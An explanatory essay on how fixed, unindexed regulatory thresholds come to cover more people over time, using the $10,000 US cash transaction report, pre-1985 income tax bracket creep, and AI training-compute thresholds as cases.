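# Unindexed Regulatory Thresholds: How They Spread to Ordinary People, and What They Show for AI Compute Rules

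## How a fixed threshold comes to cover more people

A regulatory threshold is a number above which a legal duty, tax or permission applies. Legislators use them widely. In the United States, a bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare some quantity with a set value and regulate those above it more strictly than those below it. Since 2023, governments have also written such rules for artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computation that goes into a model.

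A threshold usually serves to leave most people out of a rule. Yet many rules that legislators aimed at a few large banks, rich households or suspicious transactions now cover a great many ordinary ones, often without any amendment. This happens mostly because the number stays the same while prices or incomes rise or technology advances. A threshold that changes only if someone acts to change it is a fixed threshold. The usual remedy is indexing, a clause that adjusts the number automatically by a published measure such as consumer prices. Without indexing, growth alone can change who falls above the threshold. Threshold drift is this change in coverage while the text of the rule stays the same.

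The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, found that most of its thresholds were static and that smaller banks could come under requirements meant for larger ones solely because prices had risen. It described the problem in *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a final rule that took effect in January 2026.

### The arithmetic of drift

The first of two formulas gives the real value of a threshold, meaning what the sum is worth after removing price changes:

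real value in year t = T / Pₜ

A threshold's real value is T/Pₜ, where T is the threshold in money and Pₜ is a price index that starts at 1 in the year the law takes effect. If prices double, a $10,000 threshold has a real value of $5,000. In *Indexing, Unchained* (2020), the legal scholar Daniel Hemel gives an extreme example. In 2018 the top federal income tax rate, 37 percent, began at $600,000 for married couples filing together. If that figure stayed fixed for 440 years with inflation at 2 percent, its real value would fall to about $100, and the top rate would be, for practical purposes, a flat tax on everyone.

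The second formula gives coverage:

share covered in year t = 1 − Fₜ(T)

Here Fₜ(T) is the fraction of people whose income in year t is at or below T, so the share covered is the fraction whose income is above T.

An invented example shows how differently the two quantities behave. Suppose that incomes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, so most people have modest incomes and a few have very high ones. The share of people covered by a threshold T is then 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ), where m is the median income, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of income, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In this example, the median starts at $40,000, σ is 0.7, the threshold stays at $200,000, and incomes rise exactly as fast as prices, so nobody becomes richer in real terms.

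| Price level | Real value of the threshold | Share covered | Growth in coverage from a further 1% rise in incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 2 | $100,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | $50,000 | 37% | 1.4% |
| 8 | $25,000 | 75% | 0.6% |

When prices double, coverage rises almost ninefold. The threshold starts far out in the tail of the distribution, where there are few people. As its real value falls, it moves towards the crowded middle, and each further step takes in a larger share of the population than the last. In percentage terms, though, coverage grows fastest at the beginning, as the last column shows. Rules that cover only a small share of the population are therefore the most exposed to drift.

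The size of the multiple depends on the shape of the tail. Economists often describe the highest incomes with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people above T is proportional to T⁻ᵅ. If α is 2, doubling prices and incomes multiplies coverage by four rather than nine. Coverage still grows faster than prices whenever α is greater than 1.

### Prices, incomes or the frontier

So far prices and incomes have moved together. When they change at different rates, somebody has to decide which one the threshold should follow. Indexing it to prices keeps its purchasing power constant, while indexing it to incomes keeps its ratio to incomes constant.

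If prices double and incomes triple in the same example, a threshold left at $200,000 covers 23 percent of people. A threshold that rises with prices, to $400,000, keeps its purchasing power but covers 4.3 percent, because incomes have grown faster than prices. Only a threshold that rises with incomes, to $600,000, still covers 1.1 percent, and only if the spread of incomes stays the same. If σ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, a threshold at five times the median covers 2.2 percent. To cover a constant share of the population, a legislature would have to write the percentile itself into the law.

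Thresholds could also be indexed to nominal GDP, the money value of national output, as banks have urged. The Bank Policy Institute (2025), a trade body for large banks, told the FDIC that a $700 billion threshold in the rules for the biggest institutions would be $969 billion if it had followed nominal GDP since the end of 2019. It argued that a bank can cross a fixed threshold while its share of the banking system stays the same. The American Bankers Association also asked for GDP to replace consumer prices as the index for thresholds based on assets. Both groups represent firms that gain from higher thresholds, but the reasoning is sound if the purpose of the rule is to single out banks that are large relative to the economy. GDP would be an odd choice for a threshold on personal income, because it grows with the population as well as with income per head.

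The FDIC still chose consumer prices as the index, with an adjustment every two years, or sooner if prices have risen more than 8 percent since the last one. Some commenters on the plan pointed out that updating a number for inflation also preserves whatever was arbitrary in it to begin with.

Hemel thinks that how a tax or benefit should change over time is a value judgment about who pays and who receives. US debates about indexing turn on which measure of inflation is most "accurate", which he considers largely beside the point. Even the choice between two versions of one index can involve a lot of money. Between December 1999 and December 2016, the standard US consumer price index rose 43.5 percent, while the "chained" version, which allows for shoppers switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper, rose 37.3 percent. Congress moved the federal tax thresholds to the chained version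 in 2017, and its tax staff expected the switch to raise $133.5 billion over ten years.

Hemel also argues that an unindexed tax bracket is not a special kind of distortion. It raises taxes, as an explicit increase would, and the government can spend the money on something worthwhile. This is a fair reply to the claim that all drift is a malfunction, but it is much weaker for a reporting duty, where drift produces more forms and no revenue to offset them.

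The natural yardstick for a technology may be its leading edge. A frontier-relative threshold is set at a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the largest AI training run so far, so it rises whenever a larger run takes place. A model above the threshold this year may be below it in three years, even though its abilities haven't changed. This suits a regulator who worries about the newest and least understood models, but it works poorly for one who worries about a particular dangerous ability, which stays dangerous after the frontier has advanced.

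### Neglect, design, freeze and cut

A rule can come to cover more people by four routes, and a chart of its coverage may not reveal which one it took.

The plainest reason a fixed threshold comes to cover more people is neglect. Most US states use a dollar amount to separate felony theft from misdemeanour theft. When Herring (2020) compared these amounts in *How inflation makes your state's criminal justice system harsher today*, many states had not raised theirs in years. The amounts ranged from $200 in New Jersey to $2,500 in Texas and Wisconsin. As prices rise, stealing the same coat can go from a misdemeanour to a felony. It is unlikely that any legislature intended inflation to make its theft law harsher.

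With design, legislators leave the number unindexed because they know it will lose value. Hemel explains that a Congress that expects its successors to tax too little can leave tax brackets unindexed, so that revenue grows without anyone voting for it. In practice, neglect and design overlap. A column in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, says that inflation adjustments are among the first things Congress gives up in negotiations, to save money, and that everyone then forgets them. Its example is the tax deduction for business gifts, capped at $25 since 1962. (Here inflation shrinks a tax relief instead of widening a duty, but the mechanism is the same.) The alternative minimum tax, a second income tax calculation that Congress aimed at the rich and did not index for decades, also falls somewhere between neglect and design. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what legislators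 knew, such as the revenue forecasts they had when they voted.

A threshold freeze suspends, for some years, the increases that the law provides for, as British governments have done with income tax. In the invented example, five years of 4 percent inflation under a freeze reduce the real value of the $200,000 threshold to about $164,000 and double its coverage, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. Cutting the threshold to $164,000 would have the same effect immediately. A cut is the only route that involves no drift, because it changes the text of the law, and it is also the easiest for the public to see.

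Indexing therefore stops a threshold from covering more people just because legislators neglect to update it, but it is a weak defence against a government that wants wider coverage. Hemel calls it a default rule, meaning that it applies if the legislature does nothing and any later legislature can override it.

### Policy drift

Political scientists have a wider theory of rules that change in effect while their text stays the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argues that American social programmes protected people less and less, although Congress had cut few of them, because the programmes were not updated as society changed. Hacker calls this "drift". In one of his cases, a federal law of 1974 exempted health plans that employers finance directly from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to block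 amendments to keep the states out. Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent, but he attributes much of it to people who gain from it and prevent updates. He expects drift most where officials have little discretion in applying a policy and the political system makes new laws hard to pass. A dollar figure in a statute fits the first condition very closely, because officials cannot reinterpret a number such as $10,000.

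Hammond (2024) applies the idea of policy drift to anti-poverty laws that go for years without revision between crises. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, distinguish contractionary drift from expansionary drift. A fixed number can produce either, because inflation reduces the value of a minimum wage but widens the reach of a reporting duty. They add that drift can occur without anyone blocking an update, since legislators may have other priorities, and that pressure for an update usually comes from organised groups and well-placed politicians, seldom from voters. The FDIC's experience is consistent with this: it received more than 100 comment letters on its proposal, most of them from community banks. People who each fill in one extra form a year have no comparable lobby, which is some reason to expect that thresholds on individuals will go uncorrected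 for longer than thresholds on firms.

### Training compute as a threshold

AI rules set thresholds in arithmetic operations, where older laws used sums of money. To train a model, a developer runs it through enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output. The total number of multiplications and additions this takes is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 60 percent of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about 6 percent of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order,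 since rescinded.

Such rules target frontier models, those among the most capable or most compute-intensive of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so the statutes use a FLOP figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice on the grounds that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results are available only once the model exists, and evidence of its effects on the public only after release. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 commentary in Transformer, calls compute thresholds the best available tool for limiting the burden of AI regulation.

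Nobody in this debate treats compute as a measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it leaves out how widely people use a model, and that developers increasingly spend computation on running models rather than training them. If they used compute at all, it would be as an easily applied first filter to find developers who warrant a closer look. Heim and Koessler also want it only as an initial filter.

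Unlike a dollar, which loses value over time, 10²⁵ operations are the same amount of arithmetic in any year, so the formula for real value has no direct counterpart for a compute threshold. The formula for coverage still applies unchanged. As developers spend more and chips improve, the whole distribution of training runs shifts towards more compute, and the number of models above a fixed threshold is forecast to rise steeply. Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a model as capable as the ones legislators had in mind can fall below the threshold.

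## The $10,000 cash report under the Bank Secrecy Act

An American bank must file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury Department set that figure in 1972. Prices have since risen more than sevenfold, so a rule for unusually large sums now applies to a busy restaurant's weekend takings. Treasury has never needed an Act of Congress to raise the figure, so the report's history helps show how useful an agency's power to adjust a threshold is in practice.

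### Who files, and on whom

The reports come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes financial institutions help the government detect money laundering and other crimes. Banks, credit unions, casinos and money services businesses (firms that cash cheques, change currency or transmit money) file them with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search. Payment apps and online marketplaces send separate reports to the tax authority, under a different threshold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the system in detail in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). In fiscal 2023, banks and credit unions filed about 84 percent of the reports, and three large banks alone filed nearly 30 percent.

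A cash report gives the name, address and identification number of the person at the counter and, if that person is acting for someone else, details of the other person or business. Banks file it based on the amount alone, so it does not mean that anyone is suspected of a crime. A bank that suspects a crime files a different form, a suspicious activity report, which has lower dollar thresholds and requires a written account of what looked wrong.

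Since 1987, Treasury has required institutions to add related transactions together, so splitting the money across a day does not avoid the report. If a bank knows that several transactions are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one, even if they take place at different branches or cash machines. If a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and an employee deposits another $5,000 for the restaurant at a different branch that afternoon, the bank must report $11,000. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays under the threshold.

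Banks and credit unions can exempt some customers from the report, but not private individuals. They can exempt other banks, government bodies, companies on the major national stock exchanges and some of those companies' subsidiaries. They can also exempt firms that often withdraw cash to pay their staff, and unlisted businesses that earn no more than half of their revenue from activities that FinCEN has ruled out, such as gaming or selling motor vehicles.

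Exemptions could have offset much of the drift, since a bank could exempt a grocer whose deposits had risen above $10,000, but they do little in practice. Only about 6,000 companies are listed on the two main exchanges, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in reports in fiscal 2023. Large and regional banks told GAO that they exempt few customers because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing a report. Many smaller banks and credit unions said they exempted few because many of their business customers did not qualify.

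### A number that Treasury chose

Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in a regulation that it finalised in 1972. The 1970 Act named no amount for these reports and told Treasury to write regulations that would produce reports "highly useful" to law enforcement. People often assume that Congress set the threshold. Anthony (2026), a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House subcommittee that the Act codified the figure. The office of Senator John Kennedy, in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), complains that Congress has not updated the thresholds for more than 50 years, which is true but suggests that Congress had to. The office of Representative Barry Loudermilk, in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), correctly attributes the figure to Treasury.

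Treasury could therefore have raised the threshold at any time by amending its own regulation. Non-financial businesses have a parallel duty to report large cash payments from their customers, but the $10,000 threshold for that duty is set by statute, so only Congress can change it.

Treasury's FinCEN studied a higher threshold in 2004 with an advisory group of agencies and financial institutions, asked users of the reports about it again in 2019, and left it unchanged both times. Neglect may explain the first thirty years, but the inaction after 2004 looks more like a choice. Hacker expected drift mainly where officials have little discretion, and here they had plenty. A more likely explanation is that FinCEN's task is to supply the police forces and prosecutors who search the database, and they pay nothing for an additional report, while banks and their customers do. Lawmakers who leave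 a compute threshold to an agency should ask whom that agency serves.

The $10,000 threshold may be older than the Act. Anthony traces it to a 1945 executive order and calculates that $10,000 then would be around $180,000 today. Adjusted from 1972 instead, it would be only about $73,000, so anyone who wants to restore the threshold's original value first has to choose which year to adjust from.

The threshold's size also mattered to the Supreme Court in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which considered the Act. Anthony reads the ruling as resting on the view that a $10,000 transaction was "abnormally large". Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Anthony, who wants much less financial surveillance, argues that inflation has extended the rules that much without any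 new regulation. He is plainly right about the amounts, since a $10,000 transaction is no longer abnormal, but it is much less certain that a court would treat inflation as an extension of the rules.

### Counting the reports

For its 2024 study, GAO obtained FinCEN's data on every currency transaction report from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and a log of each time a law enforcement user opened or downloaded one through FinCEN's online portal. It added access records from the internal systems of five federal agencies that receive the data in bulk. It also sent a survey to all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and interviewed 13 banks and credit unions.

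Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, an increase of about 62 percent. They filed roughly 167 million over the ten years with detailed data. If Treasury had indexed the threshold to consumer prices starting in 1972, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut filings by 65 percent in fiscal 2023.

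| Threshold in 2023 | Real value in 1972 dollars | Reduction in fiscal 2023 filings |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,372 | none |
| $20,000 | $2,744 | 65% |
| $30,000 | $4,116 | about 80% (extrapolated) |
| $72,880 | $10,000 | at least 90% |

The extrapolated figure assumes that large cash transactions follow the Pareto distribution from the previous section. A 65 percent fall in the number of reports when the threshold doubles implies an α of about 1.5, so a 1 percent rise in the size of all transactions produces about 1.5 percent more reports.

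The 62 percent increase in reports is a poor measure of drift. The series starts in 2002, when prices had already risen more than fourfold since 1972, so most of the loss in the threshold's real value came before the first year in the count. After 2002, other forces offset part of inflation's effect. Consumer prices rose by roughly 70 percent between 2002 and 2023. With an α of 1.5 and nothing else changing, that would have more than doubled the number of reports. The number rose by much less, most likely because people moved from cash to cards.

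Other changes also affected the number of reports. New exemption rules may have reduced filings in 2009, and the pandemic may have done so in 2020. Bank software adds filings by finding related transactions that a teller would miss. Congress and Treasury also extended the duty to more kinds of institution, and the resulting growth is not drift. GAO claims only that inflation may have contributed to the increase. Its estimate of filings under an indexed threshold is firmer because it is based on the amounts on actual reports, though GAO assumes that customers would have handled their cash the same way under a different rule.

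### How many reports anyone opens

Law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded about 9 million of the 167 million reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, or 5.4 percent. This figure leaves out internal systems, where much of the searching happens, so critics go too far when they treat the other 94.6 percent as waste. Through nearly all channels, including those systems, agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the decade's reports during fiscal 2023, which is less than 3 percent. Neither percentage is a lifetime rate, because the first covers only the portal and the second covers only one year of access. Recent reports have also had less time to be accessed. Agencies had accessed 7.6 percent of the fiscal 2014 reports through the portal by the end of fiscal 2023.

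Access is also an imperfect measure of use. A portal user can download up to 5,000 reports in a session and read none of them, and the internal system of the tax authority's criminal investigators logs an access whenever someone loads a page that happens to contain information from a report. Access counts can understate use too, because portal users can read parts of a report on the search results screen without leaving a record, and a downloaded report counts once no matter how many colleagues read it. GAO also left intelligence agencies out of its study.

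Few agencies know what the reports achieve. An estimated 13 percent track their use of them, and only two of the 23 that described their tracking in the survey mentioned outcomes. The tax authority's investigators are an exception, and counted about 35 cases a year that began with a currency transaction report between fiscal 2020 and 2022. Anthony makes a similar complaint about the whole reporting system, including suspicious activity reports, noting that there were 28.7 million reports in a year but only 275 investigations by the same unit that began with one. Both counts leave out the more common use of the reports, which is searching the database for leads in cases that are already open. An estimated 91 percent of agencies use the cash reports this way at least occasionally.

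How access varies with the amount matters more to the argument about the threshold than the overall access rate. In fiscal 2023, agencies accessed about 3.4 percent of reports for more than $50,000 and about 2.2 percent of those for less. Investigators are only somewhat more interested in larger transactions, and there are far fewer of them, so well over three-quarters of the reports that agencies accessed were for less than $50,000. An indexed threshold would have spared banks from filing nine in ten reports, but it would also have eliminated most of the reports that agencies accessed.

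The type of business is a better guide than the amount to whether agencies will access a report. Agencies accessed only 1.5 to 1.8 percent of the reports on grocers, restaurants and petrol stations, the three groups that appear most often. They accessed nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. Investigators at three federal agencies, including the Secret Service, told GAO that they favoured exempting more low-risk cash businesses. Exempting established restaurants would lose fewer useful reports than raising the threshold enough to remove the same number of forms. GAO recommended that FinCEN analyse which kinds of reports go unused, then reduce their number through either exemptions or a higher threshold.

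### The case for a low threshold

Law enforcement agencies want the threshold kept or lowered. In GAO's survey, 197 of the 327 agencies replied, and GAO weighted the replies because state and local agencies were more likely to answer than federal ones. An estimated 91 percent considered the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, 76 percent thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent said a lower one would help. Criminal investigators at the IRS rejected GAO's suggestion that Treasury could raise the threshold without making the reports less valuable, and predicted that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work.

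Part of their argument is that the $10,000 threshold exposes criminals even when banks file no cash report. Criminals know about the threshold and work to stay under it, and a bank that notices the pattern must file a suspicious activity report. The lower the threshold, the more effort it takes to stay below it. A gang with $1 million in cash needs at least a hundred separate deposits, on different days or by different people, to avoid a report at $10,000. At $72,880 it would need fourteen. However, a gang with the equivalent sum in 1972 also needed only fourteen, and Treasury accepted that then.

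There are two reasons to discount the agencies' opinion a little. They get the reports free, so they would want more of them even if the reports were only sometimes useful, and they have substitutes. Without the cash reports, an estimated 90 percent of agencies could have used ordinary suspicious activity reports instead, 64 percent with similar efficiency and 26 percent with less. Some officials said, however, that a cash report can identify the person who carried the money when the bank's own records do not.

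Treasury has recently applied lower thresholds along the Mexican border. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, FinCEN can issue a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting duties in a named area for up to 180 days. According to Anthony, the first order in the current series cut the threshold for money services businesses in parts of the border region from $10,000 to $200 in 2025. One small business estimated that its reports would rise from nine a week to 50,000. A court in Texas suspended the order, comparing it to using "a blunderbuss to target a fly", and a court in California issued a similar injunction. FinCEN then reissued the order with a threshold of $1,000 and a much larger area, home to 3.2 million people.

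FinCEN renewed the order again on 2 September 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Until 1 March 2027, money services businesses in certain ZIP codes in five Texas and three New Mexico counties must report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000, in addition to the usual reports on larger transactions. Treasury says the reports give investigators the data to trace drug cartels' money. Each willful violation can bring a civil penalty of $71,545 or more.

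In 1972 prices, $1,000 is less than $140. More than fifty years of inflation cut the real value of the national threshold by 86 percent, and in these districts a single order cut what remained by another 90 percent. Treasury made this second cut openly, and the people affected could challenge it in court. The orders rest on a different power from the one Treasury used in 1972, but the contrast is still striking. Treasury has not raised the national threshold in half a century, yet it went from having no border order to issuing one at $200 within a few months.

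### What it means for customers

Most people never see the form. About 60 percent of the reports from the ten-year period involve at least one business, and the individuals in them are often owners or staff who carry cash to the bank. For them the effective threshold can be much lower than $10,000. Some banks take the details of anyone who hands over $500 or more, and others do so for every cash transaction, because a day's transactions might add up to a reportable total. Three large banks read the same rules differently and collect no details from people whose transactions are below $10,000.

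Estimates of the cost vary too widely to be of much use. FinCEN puts the time for a report at about eight minutes, and GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate an average cost of $3.40 per report. Some bankers agreed, but others estimated $10 to $81 because supervisors and compliance staff review the forms before filing. At 20.9 million reports a year, the total is between about $71 million and $1.7 billion. Banks presumably recover some of this from their customers, few of whom know they are paying for it.

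Some customers object to giving the information at all. Privacy groups worry about a vast database of lawful transactions, and about people who depend on cash, such as low-income and undocumented workers. In a 2021 FDIC survey, wanting more privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. The survey does not isolate the effect of the cash report, so it is weak evidence about the threshold.

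The worst consequence falls on people who try to avoid the form. Bank staff told GAO that customers who are uneasy about the form sometimes cancel a large deposit or split it into smaller ones. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, even when the money is honestly earned, and the bank must then file a suspicious activity report on the customer. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The IRS has also seized legally earned cash because the owners kept their deposits under $10,000, a practice that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audited in 2017.

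Drift exposes more people to this trap. In 1972 a person had no reason to split a cash deposit unless it was worth about $73,000 in today's money. Now a shopkeeper with $11,000 in the till has a reason to split it, and may well not know that two deposits of $5,500 can look like an offence.

### Attempts to raise it

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required Treasury to review the threshold, consider tying it to inflation, and report to Congress by January 2022. By September 2026 the report was more than four and a half years late. FinCEN accepted all four of GAO's recommendations in 2024 and said again in June 2025 that it was doing the necessary analysis, but GAO still lists all four as open.

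Some members of Congress have tried to force the change. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Kennedy and eight colleagues, would give Treasury 180 days to raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000. Treasury would then have to adjust it for consumer prices every five years, rounding to the nearest $1,000. The parallel reporting threshold for non-financial businesses would change in the same way. The American Bankers Association, whose members would have fewer forms to file, supports the bill. Its president says in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) that the current rule produces "a flood of data with minimal law enforcement utility".

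The bill would stop inflation from further eroding the cash report threshold, but most of the past erosion would remain, since $30,000 is only about two-fifths of the inflation-adjusted figure for 2023. It would also raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000, but without indexing them, so inflation would immediately start eroding them again. The bill expressly preserves Treasury's ability to issue border orders and to lower reporting thresholds where the law allows. In Hemel's terms, the indexing would be a default that Treasury could still override downward.

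Loudermilk's similar House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, cleared committee 30 to 24, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us. The amended bill went to the full House in March 2026, according to GovInfo (2026), the government's publications service.

Treasury now says it wants higher thresholds too. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that his department was working on increases and also wanted to give banks credit for how long they had known a customer. This could become a two-part test, in which banks report only large cash transactions by fairly new customers. Such a test would fit the evidence on access better than a higher threshold alone, if long-standing customers are mostly shops and restaurants with routine takings. But Bessent gave no figure or timetable, as PYMNTS reported in *Treasury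 Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger reform, with new rules for the programmes that institutions run against money laundering. The proposal does not change the cash report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

In November 2026 the government dropped a plan to lower a reporting-related threshold. Institutions must keep records of certain transfers across US borders above $3,000, and since 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had been considering lowering that amount to $250. FinCEN also wanted the same cut for the Travel Rule, which requires institutions to pass on identifying information with a transfer. Keely (2026), in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, reported the withdrawal on 6 November. It took effect three days later and left both thresholds at $3,000, according to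 EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The threshold for the cash report was still $10,000, and Treasury does not appear to have proposed a new figure by then.

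## Inflation and the income tax brackets before 1985

Treasury has not changed the cash report threshold in more than fifty years. Congress acted sooner on the same problem in the federal income tax, where inflation cost people money and added to their paperwork. US inflation began to accelerate in 1967, and in 1981 Congress voted to index the tax brackets from 1985. In between, it relied on occasional tax cuts, which returned most of the extra revenue but distributed it unevenly among taxpayers.

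### How a pay rise became a tax rise

The income tax applies a higher rate to each successive slice of income, or bracket. The marginal rate is the rate on a taxpayer's last dollar, and the average rate is total tax divided by income. In 1980 a married couple first subtracted a personal exemption of $1,000 for each member of the family. They paid nothing on the first $3,400 of taxable income, known as the zero bracket amount. *Federal Income Tax Brackets and Maximum Tax Rates* lists rates of 14 percent on the next $2,100 and 16 percent on the $2,100 after that, and the rates climbed to 70 percent. The same schedule had applied in 1979, and every amount in it was fixed in dollars.

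Bracket creep is the rise in real tax when inflation pushes up money incomes but the brackets stay fixed. In *Federal Income Tax Reform in 1985*, Tatom (1985) followed a family of four on the 1980 median income under this schedule. He assumed that their pay rose by 26 percent by 1984, exactly as much as prices, and that they had no other deductions.

| | 1980 | 1984, fixed amounts | 1984, amounts rising with prices |
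|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $21,023 | $26,489 | $26,489 |
| Exemptions | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,040 |
| Taxable income | $17,023 | $22,489 | $21,449 |
| Tax | $2,511 | $3,914 | $3,163 |
| Marginal rate | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Average rate | 11.9% | 14.8% | 11.9% |

The family's pay rises by $5,466. Their exemptions are still worth $4,000, so the whole rise is taxable. They pay 24 percent on the first $3,177, which takes them to the top of their bracket at $20,200, and 28 percent on the remaining $2,289. Their tax rises by 56 percent, while prices and pay rise by only 26 percent. They pay $751 more than if their tax had kept pace with prices, or about $595 in 1980 money, and their real income after tax falls by 3.2 percent.

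Only about $92 of the extra $751 comes from the move into the 28 percent bracket. The family would have paid the rest even if the 24 percent bracket had no upper limit, because inflation had reduced the real value of the income ranges that were untaxed or taxed at lower rates. The name "bracket creep" is therefore slightly misleading. *Indexing the Individual Income Tax for Inflation* (Sanders and Greene 1980), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), calculated the effect of 13.3 percent inflation and found that most taxpayers would pay a larger share of their income in tax without changing brackets.

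### Why revenue outran income

The elasticity of a tax measures how fast its revenue grows relative to income. For one taxpayer and a small pay rise, it is simply the marginal rate divided by the average rate:

elasticity = percentage change in tax / percentage change in income ≈ marginal rate / average rate

For the median family in 1980, this elasticity is 24/11.9, or about 2. For a family on half the median income it is 3.7, because the family's average tax rate is low but it still pays 16 percent on its last dollar. At very high incomes, the marginal and average rates are close together and the elasticity approaches 1.

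Sanders and Greene put the elasticity of the whole income tax at about 1.5, based on studies that ranged from 1.3 to 1.9, which means that a 10 percent rise in all incomes raises revenue by about 15 percent. They expected inflation to add around $22 billion to income tax receipts in fiscal 1981. They explain that inflation raises revenue more than real growth does because much of the income from real growth goes to newly employed people, who are taxed from the bottom of the schedule up, while inflation mostly raises the pay of people who already have jobs.

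Whether inflation hurt poorer or richer families more depends on the measure. In Sanders and Greene's example of 13.3 percent inflation, a couple with two children and an income of $10,000 would pay 57 percent more tax, while a similar family with $50,000 would pay 23.6 percent more. But the poorer family would lose only 1.5 percent of its real after-tax income, compared with 2.1 percent for the richer one, because the poorer family's tax was so small to begin with. Larger families lost more than smaller ones with the same income because they relied more on the exemptions.

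High rates also reached many more people. In 1967, 2.5 percent of taxable returns had income in a bracket of 30 percent or more. By 1979 the share had risen to about 20.6 percent, while consumer prices had slightly more than doubled. Inflation does not account for all of this increase, because real incomes also grew and Congress changed the tax schedule several times.

### Tax cuts instead of indexing

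Congress cut income taxes in 1969, 1971, 1975, 1976, 1977 and 1978. Together, the cuts nearly cancelled the effect of inflation. Between 1967 and 1979 the tax took an average of 12.1 percent of personal income, excluding benefits and other untaxed income. Sanders and Greene estimate that an indexed tax would have taken 11.7 percent. The gap varied from year to year, with taxpayers paying slightly less than under indexing in the early 1970s but 13.4 percent of their income instead of 12.3 percent in 1979. Some of the gap in 1968 and 1969 came from a surcharge Congress voted for to fund the Vietnam War, rather than from inflation.

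Taxpayers varied widely around the average. Sanders and Greene compared the actual tax on 1978 incomes with what the tax would have been under the 1967 law if Congress had indexed its brackets, standard deduction and exemptions to consumer prices.

| Income in 1978 | Share of returns | Average tax, actual law | Average tax, indexed 1967 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000–10,000 | 21.7% | $458 | $606 |
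| $10,000–15,000 | 16.0% | $1,171 | $1,202 |
| $15,000–20,000 | 13.1% | $1,972 | $1,824 |
| $20,000–30,000 | 14.6% | $3,262 | $2,812 |
| $30,000–50,000 | 6.5% | $6,437 | $5,021 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 1.5% | $16,778 | $12,013 |

People with incomes below $15,000, who filed nearly two-thirds of all returns, did better on average under the periodic cuts than they would have under indexing. Most of the cuts raised the personal exemption and the standard deduction, which matter most at low incomes, and did much less to adjust the higher brackets. Inflation raised everyone's taxes, and Congress then chose whom to compensate, without having to vote for the higher taxes that resulted for the middle and upper brackets. A legislator could defend this redistribution on its merits, but it's hard to tell how much of it Congress intended.

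### The arguments over indexing

Supporters of indexing mainly argued that taxes should not rise without a vote. Voters can hold legislators responsible only for a tax increase they can see. Hemel replies that bracket creep raises useful revenue just as an explicit increase would, but this doesn't address accountability. Supporters also said that automatic revenue encouraged government spending, but the evidence for this was weak. Congress had returned most of the money, and Canada's federal spending rose sharply in the three years after indexing began there in 1974, as the government fought unemployment.

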